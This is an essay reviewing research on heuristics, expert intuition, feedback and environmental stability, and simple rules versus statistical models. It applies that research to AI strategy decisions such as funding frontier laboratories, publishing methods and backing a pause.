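# Feedback and environmental stability as preconditions for trustworthy heuristics in AI strategy

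## Heuristics, feedback and the decisions of AI strategy

A heuristic is a way of judging or choosing that deliberately uses little of the available information. For example, a shopper might take the first apple that looks ripe and is cheap enough, or a saver might split her money equally between the funds on offer. In *Heuristic decision making*, the psychologists Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) treat it as an open empirical question whether such shortcuts save effort but cause more errors, as theorists long assumed. They point out that the assumptions behind supposedly rational models don't hold for many decisions either.

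Two bodies of research have made heuristics respectable. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that experienced people's fast judgments deserve trust where the environment is regular and they have had a proper chance to learn it. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) reports that simple rules often do as well as elaborate models, or better, when data are few and outcomes are hard to predict.

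AI strategy consists of high-level choices about how to influence the course of advanced artificial intelligence, such as whom to fund, what to publish and whether to slow down. Most of these choices are new, few people make the same one twice, and the results come late or in a form that nobody can interpret. These conditions seem bad for trained intuition, but they may favor simple rules, which are supposed to cope with scarce data. Much of the disagreement about whether to trust heuristics in AI strategy comes from people drawing opposite conclusions from these same facts.

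Two common reasons for using heuristics, that they save time and thought and that people often can't carry out anything more complicated, carry less weight in AI strategy than elsewhere. A foundation can spend months and hire analysts before it commits a large grant. The philosophy paper *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that it is sensible to settle for a satisfactory apple within seconds, but not obviously sensible to choose an orchard that way. When the stakes are high, institutions should judge a heuristic mainly by whether it leads to good decisions.

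### Three things called heuristics

People in this debate use "heuristic" for skilled intuition, explicit simple rules, and inherited moral or practical rules, and the evidence behind each is different.

Skilled intuition is a fast judgment that comes from recognising patterns learned through experience. For example, a nurse on a ward for newborns senses that an infant is ill before the blood tests come back. Kahneman and Klein adopt the account of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and that memory provides the answer. The nurse may be unable to name the cue, just as a child can't explain how she tells a dog from a cat.

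Kahneman and Klein would not call this a heuristic. They reserve the word for quick answers that people produce without skill, often by answering an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, when people are told that a student named Julie read fluently at age four and are asked to guess her grade average at graduation, most choose one about as impressive as her early reading, although the link between the two is weak. A skilled judgment and a guess of this kind feel the same to the person making them, so a veteran's sense that a laboratory's founders are trustworthy could be either.

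A simple rule is a heuristic stated in words or numbers so that anyone can apply it. The best known is "divide the money equally", which researchers call the 1/N rule because each of N options gets 1/N of the money. Another is satisficing, which means setting a standard in advance, looking at the options one at a time, and taking the first that meets it. Companies write narrower rules for themselves. The network-equipment maker Cisco had a rule that an acquisition target could have at most 75 employees, at least 75% of them engineers. A funder of AI work could likewise decide to back only laboratories whose boards can dismiss the chief executive. Such a rule doesn't have to be based on anyone's experience, because an outsider can apply it to past cases, if there are any, and count how often it would have done well.

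People inherit rules such as "do not deceive" or "keep your promises" through upbringing, custom and professional practice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that obeying common-sense morality often leads to unexpected good outcomes and that breaking it often leads to unexpected bad ones. The forum comment *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* quotes this argument and questions it. If Karnofsky is right, the support for these rules comes from a very long history of trials by very many people, almost none of whom kept records. Nobody can rerun that history as one can rerun the 1/N rule on old share prices. Many people also hold these rules for reasons unrelated to results, such as the belief that deceit is wrong in itself, and so don't need a track record to justify them.

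Equal division beating an optimising model gives no support to anyone's gut feeling, and the skill of experienced nurses is no evidence for keeping promises. An argument that moves from one kind of heuristic to another needs an extra step, which people often leave out.

### What an environment can teach

In this literature, an environment is a class of situations in which someone makes a judgment, together with the links between cues and outcomes in those situations. Buying melons is an environment in which smell and weight are cues and taste is the outcome.

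Validity is how well the available cues predict the outcomes that matter. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a burning building, which very likely shows early signs that it is about to collapse. They contrast this with trading shares, where there is very likely no public information that predicts how a share will do, because the price would already reflect it. Outcomes can still be uncertain when validity is high. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill still improves her bets.

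Stability is how far those links stay the same over time. A commuter who has learned which train has empty seats can no longer rely on that knowledge when the railway changes the timetable. People can learn patterns of change, such as the seasons, so the problem is change that past experience gives them no way to anticipate.

Feedback is information about how a judgment turned out. A cook who tastes the soup gets fast, clear feedback. Parents who choose a school get slow feedback, and even after years it is ambiguous, because they can't tell how the child would have done elsewhere. Feedback can also be selective. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a personnel manager who hires based on a test and therefore never finds out how the low scorers would have performed.

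Hogarth had earlier introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. In a kind environment, people learn the right lessons from experience because the situations they learn from match those where they apply the lessons. In a wicked one, they learn the wrong lessons or none. His standard example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the people whose illness he then correctly predicted. His feedback was quick and plentiful, but it misled him because every case seemed to confirm his method.

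Policy scholars use "wicked" in a different sense. A "wicked problem", a term the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made famous in 1973, is a public problem, such as urban poverty, that resists any agreed formulation and has no clear point at which it counts as solved. The typhoid ward was not wicked in this sense, because everyone agreed on the aim and handwashing would have achieved it. AI strategy may well be wicked in both senses, but the fact that people can't agree on what the problem is does not show that experience misleads them about it.

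Under deep uncertainty, people cannot specify or cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. A die roll is uncertain, but not deeply, because the six outcomes and their odds are known. The engineers planning to reinforce London's Thames flood wall for the next hundred years faced deep uncertainty, because the available climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. Too low a wall would leave historic districts open to flooding, and too high a wall would waste billions of pounds. Unawareness is worse still, because some relevant possibility has not occurred to anyone, or has occurred to them only in vague outline. A family that insured its restaurant against fire and theft in 2018 probably did not consider that the government might order every restaurant in the country to close.

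### Explicit calculation and the fear of it

The main alternative to heuristics is explicit calculation. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a funder can pay for scholarships in AI safety research or for a new AI laboratory that promises to be more careful than its rivals. She counts the scholarships as a sure gain of 100 units. She gives the laboratory a 10% chance of raising standards across the industry, worth 5,000, and a 90% chance of merely adding one more competitor to the race, worth −300. The laboratory's expected value is then

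0.10 × 5,000 + 0.90 × (−300) = 500 − 270 = 230,

and the laboratory wins, 230 to 100.

If the chance of success is 5% instead of 10%, the same calculation gives −35 and the scholarships become the better choice. The answer changes at about 7.5%, and it is hard to see what evidence a funder could use to determine whether the true chance is above or below that. She may also have overlooked an outcome, such as a 3% chance that the newcomer frightens its rivals into cutting their safety tests, worth −10,000. If those three points come out of the 90%, the total falls from 230 to −61.

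People fear acting naively on such calculations because one large guessed number can determine the result, and someone who already wants to found a laboratory can easily guess a number that justifies it. The same method would also justify misleading a regulator whenever the assumed benefit was large enough. A careful analyst would reduce these risks by trying a range of probabilities and allowing for what she may have missed. The risks therefore do not refute explicit calculation, but they make a rule that ignores the guessed numbers look less foolish.

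### Fit between rule and environment

Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which someone uses it. Todd and Gigerenzer borrow Simon's image of mind and world as the two blades of a pair of scissors, whose cutting nobody can explain by studying one blade. For example, the rule "if you recognise one of two tennis players, predict that she will win" works because people talk about winners, so having heard of a player is a valid cue. The same rule would fail for judging the size of Chernobyl, which people know for its accident, and few people use it there. On this view no heuristic is good or bad in itself, and anyone who recommends one should describe the environment it suits. Cisco's acquisition rule, for instance, would bring a restaurant chain many engineers it doesn't need. Todd and Gigerenzer leave open how people work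 out which environment they are in, and so which heuristic to use.

### Three decisions

A philanthropist may have to decide whether to fund a new frontier laboratory, a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. The founders promise to be more careful than their rivals, but their company will also compete with those rivals and may push all of them to move faster. Few funders will face this choice more than once or twice. Some evidence, such as whether the laboratory keeps its early promises, will be available within a few years, but it could take decades to learn whether the laboratory made the world safer. Even then, the funder could hardly attribute the result to her grant, because other investors might have provided the money, or the founders might have joined an existing company.

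Decisions about publication are more ordinary. A research team that finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably has to decide whether to release the method, which would help other safety researchers but would also help every developer build a more capable product. An active group might face this kind of decision several times a year, and within months of publishing it can see who has taken up the method. The harm is much harder to see, since a competitor might have found the same thing a few weeks later. The feedback is also selective in the same way as the personnel manager's, because a team that withholds a finding never learns what publishing it would have done.

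A scientist, a company or a legislator may also have to decide whether to back a pause, meaning a halt to the training of more capable models until developers meet some safety condition. A pause could give safety researchers more time, or it could let developers who ignore it take the lead. Calls for a pause may be frequent, but the models, rivals and terms differ each time, so an earlier decision is a poor guide to the next. Supporters don't find out whether a pause would have worked if it never happens, and if it happens and no disaster follows, they can't tell whether the pause prevented one. A head of government might at least be able to tell that her decision caused the halt, but no one could measure the effect of one signature among thousands.

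These decisions are all hard to learn from, though not equally so. Publication decisions recur, and some of their results are visible quickly. A funder of laboratories gets almost no repetition or quick feedback.

### Five views

Kahneman and Klein trust intuition only where valid cues exist and the judge has had long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback, and they put the validity of long-term political forecasts close to zero. Todd and Gigerenzer hold that a simple rule can be the more accurate choice when samples are small and predictability is poor. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, separate the rationality of how people decide from the rationality of what they choose, and argue that heuristics offer a way forward for people who have no idea what their acts will do in the long run. But *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks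 why a rule's success on local problems should carry over to problems on the scale of the long-term future. Hogarth and colleagues suggest deliberately building kind learning environments, for instance through simulations in which people experience many outcomes in a row. For AI strategy, that would mean finding ways to supply the feedback it lacks.

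## The view that intuition needs a regular environment and quick feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began working together. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, and Klein had spent much of his looking for ways to get executives to rely on expert intuition. After several years, they largely agreed on when a professional's intuition deserves trust, and they subtitled their joint paper "A Failure to Disagree". Their remaining differences were largely a matter of taste. They admit that Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts get their comeuppance, while Klein enjoys hearing about bureaucratic procedures that fail.

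### Chess masters and fire commanders

Klein's field, naturalistic decision making, is the study of how experienced people make decisions in their work. It grew out of research on chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position and found that they thought of a few very good moves almost at once, while weaker players often never considered the best move. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a board briefly and asked them to recall it. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that masters remembered the board better than novices when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random.

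The chess masters' advantage came from learned patterns rather than better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that masters had learned between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, and a familiar one brought a good move to mind. Simon's account of intuition as recognition grew out of this work.

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of fire companies, who have to decide too quickly to draw up a list of options and compare them. The researchers guessed that commanders would narrow the choice to two options. In fact the commanders usually thought of only one. Klein's name for what they did is recognition-primed decision, and it goes roughly like this:

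1. The commander recognises the fire as a kind she has met before, in reality or in years of talking and thinking about fires.
2. The recognition brings a plausible plan to mind, such as sending a crew in through the back door.
3. She imagines carrying out the plan in this particular building.
4. If it seems to work, she gives the order. If she sees a problem, she tries to change the plan.
5. If she can't easily fix the plan, she drops it and takes the next most plausible one through the same steps.

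This is a form of satisficing, and it works because the commander's experience brings good plans to mind early. A novice who followed the same steps could settle on a bad plan because she didn't notice its flaws.

The research on commanders is better evidence of how they decide than of how often they are right. Researchers in this field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and past success, and seldom have a numerical score to check. Larrick and Feiler warn that an astrologer can also reason fluently and consistently, even when her predictions are unrelated to what happens. Firefighters at least face a check that astrologers can avoid, because they see whether a building collapses.

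Research on the nurses who sense that a newborn is ill provides stronger evidence on this point. Researchers questioned the nurses closely about particular cases and found a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training course. The nurses' intuition therefore rested on signs in the infants that other people could learn to see.

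Putting such knowledge into words can make judgment worse. In a 2004 experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, an accurate list of everything visible in it, or the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, probably because it drew their attention to features they would otherwise have passed over.

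### Confidence and accuracy

Kahneman's field, heuristics and biases, began with failures of intuition. In 1955, as a psychologist in the Israeli army, he used field tests and interviews to assess candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well the man would do. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He still felt just as strongly that he knew the next candidate, and he named this feeling the illusion of validity.

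Training in statistics doesn't seem to solve the problem. In their first joint study, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked sophisticated researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various experiments. When the researchers relied on intuition, they failed to apply rules they knew.

People can't detect a bad intuition by introspection, because it feels just like a good one. Suppose a researcher asks one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, asks another group the same question about $30,000, and then asks both groups to estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein would expect the groups' average estimates to differ by about $35,000. The high number makes people think of Mercedes and the low one makes them think of Volkswagen, but people confidently deny that the number affected them.

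Confidence also depends on how consistent the evidence is, even if the evidence is poor. A funder who hears the same praise of a founder from four people will feel surer than if she had heard it from one, although all four may have heard it at the same dinner. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

Klein had met experts who seemed to know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and a good physician may notice that a patient fits no familiar pattern and deliberately search for the diagnosis. The two men reconciled this with Kahneman's experience by distinguishing the physician's ability to notice something odd about a patient from the ability to notice that one's own intuition is unsound, which they think even experts mostly lack. They therefore advise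 anyone evaluating an intuition to ignore how sure the person feels and to look at the environment and the person's history of learning it.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions are valid cues and a proper chance to learn them, and a situation can meet one without the other. A share trader gets quick, clear feedback every day but very likely has no valid cues to learn. Fires in tall buildings follow physical laws, but firefighters who enter a skyscraper whose steel has unexpected damage to its heat shielding have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves.

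The amount of practice needed varies a great deal by task. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Chess masters are said to need about 10,000 hours, although some players have become grandmasters in 3,000. Talent matters too, and so does the kind of practice, because people stop improving when their cases are all easy. Larrick and Feiler suggest that video games are ideal for learning, since their regularities are fixed, the cues are obvious, and a player whose character dies can try again at once.

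The psychologist James Shanteau had already sorted professions in a similar way in *Competence in experts* (1992). He argued that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied different kinds. Critics had looked mainly at fields such as clinical psychology, where experts judge human behavior, while admirers had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same.

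In his review, Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

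In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who study predictions about AI, later listed the features that go with good and bad performance. The table gives their list in slightly plainer words.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behavior |
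| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is hard to predict |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| they can break the problem into parts | they can't break the problem into parts |
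| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

It is hard to tell from these lists which features make judgment reliable, because the features tend to occur together. A grain inspector judges samples that don't change, and she sees similar ones every day. A court judge must predict how a stranger will behave after release, and may never learn what that person did. The professions also attract different people, so the lists can't rule out that livestock judges are simply more capable to begin with.

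*The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) avoids some of these difficulties by comparing two tasks done by weather forecasters, predicting temperature and predicting precipitation. Its main finding is that accuracy differed far more between the two tasks than between forecasters. The predictability of the task was an excellent guide to the accuracy of the forecasts. These forecasters were good at both tasks and agreed with one another, and weather forecasters in general are unusually well calibrated. In a 1977 study, when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make forecasts every day and learn within a day whether it rained.

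### Skill in one part of a job

The same forecasters are worse at predicting hail. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" when a professional has real skill in some of her tasks and little or none in others, and they believe this is the norm. An auditor may be reliable when assessing money owed to a company but much less so when looking for signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially, but not whether its shares are underpriced.

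Larrick and Feiler report a similar case in American football. Pundits can estimate quite accurately how many points one team will win by, but they can't predict which teams will do better than the published estimate, even though both tasks seem to outsiders to draw on knowledge of football.

Kahneman thought this mixture helps explain the illusion of validity. Intelligence analysts may know a great deal about a country and may often have been right about what its government would do next week, but their feedback on long-range judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. The confidence they gained on short-range questions can therefore extend to long-range ones, and neither they nor the people who consult them can easily tell where their skill ends.

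### How experience misleads

Wicked environments are more dangerous than environments with nothing to learn, because experience in them seems to teach a lesson, whereas a sensible person with nothing to learn might notice that she isn't learning. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, an essay by the software engineer Brooker, describes how Hogarth and colleagues think L, the information people learn from, can fail to match T, the information they need when they apply the lesson. In a wicked environment, L may cover only part of T, include things that don't belong in T, partly overlap with T, or have nothing to do with it.

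A match between L and T is necessary for accurate judgment but doesn't guarantee it, since people can draw bad conclusions from good data. The distinction helps locate the source of an error. If someone misjudges even though L and T match, her reasoning is at fault, but when they don't match, even careful reasoning may not prevent the error. Brooker gives the example of the Chernobyl operators, whose experience of running the reactor did not include the design faults that mattered on the night of the accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, who later defended the operators, asked how they could have compensated for faults they did not know about.

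In the case of the physician who spread typhoid with his unwashed hands, L consisted of patients he had touched. He needed to know what would have happened to the same patients if he had not touched them, and he could not have learned this from any number of further examinations. He would have had to make some predictions without touching anyone, or wash his hands and see whether his predictions were still accurate.

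Recruiters face a less obvious version of the same problem. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people stay so confident in judgments that are often wrong. Part of their answer was that people have difficulty looking for evidence against those judgments. Suppose 100 people apply for 40 jobs, and 70 of the 100 would do well if hired. A recruiter with no skill, who in effect chooses at random, will on average hire 28 people who do well and 12 who don't. She sees 28 successes and 12 failures and concludes that she is a good judge of people.

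She never finds out that 42 of the 60 people she rejected would also have done well. She was right about 28 of the people she hired and 18 of those she rejected, or 46 out of 100. She would have done slightly better by tossing a coin for each applicant. A skilled recruiter might have hired 40 people of whom 36 did well, but someone who had never met a skilled recruiter would not know that 28 was a poor score. If the company also trains its new staff well, the success rate may rise to 85%, and the recruiter will take credit for the training.

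Experiments on incomplete feedback have produced errors of this sort. Larrick and Feiler describe a study they published with Jordan Tong in 2013, in which people tried to learn the demand for a product from past sales. Participants saw the exact demand when stock was left over, but when they sold out, they learned only that demand had been higher than their stock. They came to underestimate average demand, even though they had training in the basics of managing supplies and an incentive to be accurate.

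Suppose monthly demand for coats is equally likely to be 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140, with an average of 100, and a shop stocks 100 a month. Sales will be 60, 80, 100, 100 or 100, which average 88. A manager who mistakes sales for demand will order 88 next time. Her sales will then average about 81, which will seem to confirm that she had been ordering too much.

Delay is a separate problem because it makes feedback less likely to arrive and harder to interpret. An emergency physician sees whether a patient survives the night, but usually not how he is a year later. Even if she found out, other doctors would have treated him in the meantime, and he might not have taken his pills. A record of thousands of patients could separate these influences, but one doctor probably couldn't do so from memory.

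The requirement is less strict than it first appears, because beginners can learn regularities that other people discovered. Larrick and Feiler point out that nobody needs to find out personally which mushrooms are poisonous, because others have died learning it. Medical students start from the results of thousands of studies and only then practice on patients. But somebody must have had informative feedback at some point. Doctors taught each other bloodletting for centuries, and the long tradition made it look better supported than it was.

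### When formulas do better than experts

Simple statistical formulas can predict better than intuition where cues are weak. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, in predicting outcomes such as success at college and whether patients relapsed. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

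A formula of this kind usually multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. A college might predict a student's grades by giving one weight to her school marks and another to her test score. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Robyn Dawes calls such a formula a "proper linear model" when the weights are chosen to make its predictions fit known outcomes as closely as possible.

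In a study he reported in 1970, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians patients' scores on a personality test with 11 scales and asked them to judge who was psychotic and who was neurotic. The research drew on 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. For each clinician, Goldberg then worked out a formula that weighted the scores to reproduce that clinician's judgments as closely as possible. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it came from.

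Such a formula contains no medical knowledge beyond the clinician's. What it does is apply her policy in the same way every time. Real clinicians give different answers to the same case on different days, perhaps because they are tired or have just seen a striking patient. Psychologists who follow Egon Brunswik, an early student of how people use cues, express the cost of this with correlations. If we leave aside anything the judge knows that a weighted sum can't capture, then

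accuracy = match × consistency × predictability.

Match is how closely the judge's weights resemble the best ones, consistency is how closely she follows her own weights, and predictability is how well the best formula could do with the same cues. Suppose a clinician has a match of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.7, and her task has a predictability of 0.5. Her accuracy is the product, 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. A formula that uses her weights has a consistency of 1, so its accuracy is 0.45. If predictability is zero, accuracy is zero however consistent the clinician or the formula is.

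Formulas often outperform human judgment, but not always. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies that compared clinical judgment with mechanical prediction, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formula was better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. The formula won by a large margin on tasks as different as diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. Clinicians matched or beat the formula in more than half the studies, but where the two tie, the formula is still likely to be faster and cheaper.

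Kahneman and Klein don't think these results show that experts are stupid, because the tasks were mostly noisy or very complex, the formulas were often wrong too, and the studies didn't find strong cues that clinicians had missed. Given enough experience and quick feedback, people do find strong cues, except in wicked environments. They are bad at finding weak cues and using them consistently. Kahneman and Klein think formulas also have a clear advantage at the opposite extreme, where a task is so predictable that the main danger is an occasional lapse of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports.

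Building a formula has demanding conditions of its own. Kahneman and Klein list five:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable and measurable outcome to predict
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost of building it
- a low likelihood that changing conditions will make it obsolete

Lenders can meet these conditions because they have records of many loans, can see who failed to repay, and make enough decisions to recover the cost of developing a formula. Kahneman and Klein consider replacing loan officers with formulas a clear improvement because the decisions are quicker, cheaper, and less dependent on the applicant's sex or race. They still want people to monitor the formula in case conditions change, although people who supervise a machine tend to become less alert.

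### What follows for AI strategy

Armstrong and Sotala applied the expertise research to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, a question that matters to AI strategists. The only task feature they found clearly favorable was that people expect such predictions to be wrong sometimes. Most experts would get no feedback on their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala also claimed that data confirmed their pessimism, reporting that experts and non-experts had made indistinguishable predictions.

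That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but they took it to mean that the predictor was an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which removes their direct evidence about experts in AI, but the argument from the task features doesn't depend on the spreadsheet.

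A 1973 survey of experts offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. The most common answer to when computers would show adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted in a review of such forecasts that the survey had held up fairly well. One good survey is weak evidence of skill, since some group of forecasters was likely to be roughly right by chance.

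Kahneman and Klein's conditions allow that people who work on AI strategy have some good intuitions. If expertise is usually fractionated, a veteran grantmaker may be good at telling whether a research team will finish what it starts, because she has watched many teams and found out within a year or two whether they did. Someone who has spent a decade drafting legislation may sense correctly that a committee will reject a clause. Neither has had a comparable chance to learn whether a new laboratory makes the world safer. A grantmaker who is rightly confident about a team may feel equally confident about the effect of funding it, and her colleagues may defer to her on both.

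Her intuition might still be correct, and it might point to something worth investigating. But she can't offer her years in the field, or how strongly she feels, as a reason for others to accept it. For decisions where experts are prone to overconfidence, Kahneman and Klein recommend a method of Klein's called the premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts people tend to suppress once an organization has committed itself. The method can bring out reasons for failure, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

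Fitting a formula is hardly an alternative to intuition for deciding whether to fund a new frontier laboratory, because that decision meets almost none of the five conditions. A research group might eventually fit a formula to predict how quickly others will adopt a published method, but not how much harm its adoption will do.

Kahneman and Klein's argument has less clear implications for simple rules that nobody has fitted to past cases, such as backing only laboratories whose boards can dismiss the chief executive. A funder could apply this rule consistently from the first day, and consistency accounts for much of the advantage that formulas have over people. But Goldberg's formulas did well because the clinicians' weights were already roughly right. If a board's power to dismiss the chief executive has nothing to do with safety, applying the rule consistently won't help the funder choose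 safer laboratories. Kahneman and Klein explain what is needed to build a formula from past cases, but they don't say how to choose a rule when there are no such cases.

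## The view that simple rules do best when data are few and conditions change

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that people often predict better when they ignore part of what they know. If he is right, a funder with too few past cases to fit a formula may do almost as well without one.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that simple rules often save effort without sacrificing accuracy. Past a certain point, more information or calculation makes predictions worse, even if it takes no extra effort. They call this a less-is-more effect, though they don't mean that the less people know, the better they do. Even a foundation with time and analysts to spare may therefore have reason to use a simple rule.

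One of their examples is catching a ball. To calculate where a high ball will land, a baseball player would need its speed, angle and spin, as well as the wind. Instead, players fix their eyes on the ball, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, which brings them to where it lands. Dogs catch frisbees in a similar way, which suggests that evolution helped produce the method. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* points out that institutions lack this kind of support for their ways of deciding, because they learn them and never evolve them. A foundation that wants to defend a simple rule therefore needs Gigerenzer's statistical argument.

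### Take-the-best

The rule that Gigerenzer's group has tested most is take-the-best. It is a way of judging which of two things has more of something, such as which of two towns has more inhabitants, from cues with yes-or-no answers. The user begins by working out from past cases how good each cue is:

validity of a cue = correct inferences using the cue ÷ possible inferences using the cue.

A cue allows an inference only when one town has the feature and the other lacks it. Suppose that in 50 past pairs only one town had a top-league football team, and that this town was the larger one 45 times. The validity of the football cue is then 45/50 = 0.9. Suppose also that the validity is 0.8 for having a university, 0.7 for a main-line station and 0.6 for an airport. For a new pair of towns, the user follows three steps:

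1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the towns differ.
3. Infer that the town with the feature is larger.

Suppose town A has a university and nothing else on the list, while town B has a station and an airport but no university. Neither has a football team, so the user moves on to universities. Only A has one, so she picks A without looking at the station or the airport, both of which favor B.

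Someone who counted the features would pick B by two to one. Researchers call this tallying. Unlike take-the-best, which ignores most of the cues, tallying counts them all equally, however good each one is. A statistician would probably use multiple regression, the standard way of fitting a weighted formula to past cases.

Decision theorists had a low opinion of rules like take-the-best. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1993 that deciding on one cue at a time was rarely appropriate, but they didn't test this claim.

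### Why a biased rule can be more accurate

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules with a standard result from statistics. Suppose someone wants to predict a quantity whose true value is T. What she will observe is T + e, where e is noise, meaning luck that averages zero and that nobody could predict. Her prediction P depends on the sample of past cases she happened to learn from, and a different sample would have led her to a different P. Let M be the average of P over all the samples of that size that she might have drawn. Then

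P − (T + e) = (P − M) + (M − T) − e.

Now square both sides and take the average over all samples and all noise. P − M averages zero because M is the average of P. The noise also averages zero, and it is unrelated to the sample she learned from. The products of different terms therefore drop out, and only the squares remain:

expected squared error = (M − T)² + average of (P − M)² + average of e² = bias² + variance + noise.

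Bias is how far off a rule's predictions are on average, and variance is how much they change from sample to sample. "Bias" here doesn't imply faulty reasoning, as it does in Kahneman's work, where it means a departure from logic or probability theory.

Take a true value of 10 and leave out the noise, which is the same for every rule. A complex rule averages exactly 10 but has a variance of 9. For instance, half of the possible samples might lead to a prediction of 7 and the other half to 13. A simple rule averages 8 with a variance of 1, because half of the samples lead to 7 and half to 9. The expected squared errors are

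complex rule: (10 − 10)² + 9 = 9

simple rule: (8 − 10)² + 1 = 5.

The simple rule predicts better even though it is biased. Averaging the complex rule's predictions over many samples would give the right answer, but a forecaster usually has only one sample.

If doubling the number of cases halves both variances, the two rules have equal error, since the complex rule's falls to 4.5 and the simple rule's to 4 + 0.5. With any more data than that, the complex rule is better, because more data doesn't reduce the simple rule's bias. The calculation assumes that the true value is still 10 when the prediction falls due, so it covers scarce data but not yet changing conditions.

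Gigerenzer and Brighton found the same pattern when they fitted curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 days. Curves with more bends fitted the sample better, but a curve with a moderate number of bends best predicted the other days. Very flexible curves predicted badly because they had bent to follow accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting. Gigerenzer and Brighton then invented a climate whose true pattern they knew. A curve with too few bends to match that pattern predicted better than a flexible one that could have matched it exactly.

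Take-the-best seems to do well for this reason. In a test with real cities, it became less accurate when Gigerenzer and Brighton recalculated each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues had failed to separate. In the example of the towns, this would mean calculating the university cue's validity only for pairs that the football cue had failed to separate, since those are the only pairs it is used for. The recalculated validities rest on fewer and fewer pairs, so the order of the cues depends more on chance.

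The careful version of take-the-best does sometimes beat the ordinary one, as it did in one of two artificial environments that Gigerenzer and Brighton built. The cues in that environment were unrelated to one another, and each outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Theorists had already proved that ordinary take-the-best has no bias in such an environment, but it still lost because its variance was higher. So even advocates of take-the-best can't always tell from an environment's structure whether the rule will win there.

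### Contests over known outcomes

The first evidence for tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, came from Robyn Dawes and others in the 1970s. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, links Dawes's interest in simple methods to psychiatrists who spent weeks theorising about a patient's "delusion" that turned out to be true. When Dawes told conferences that tallying could predict about as well as regression, distinguished members of the audience said it was impossible. His early comparisons were flawed because he and his colleagues tested regression, but not tallying, on new cases.

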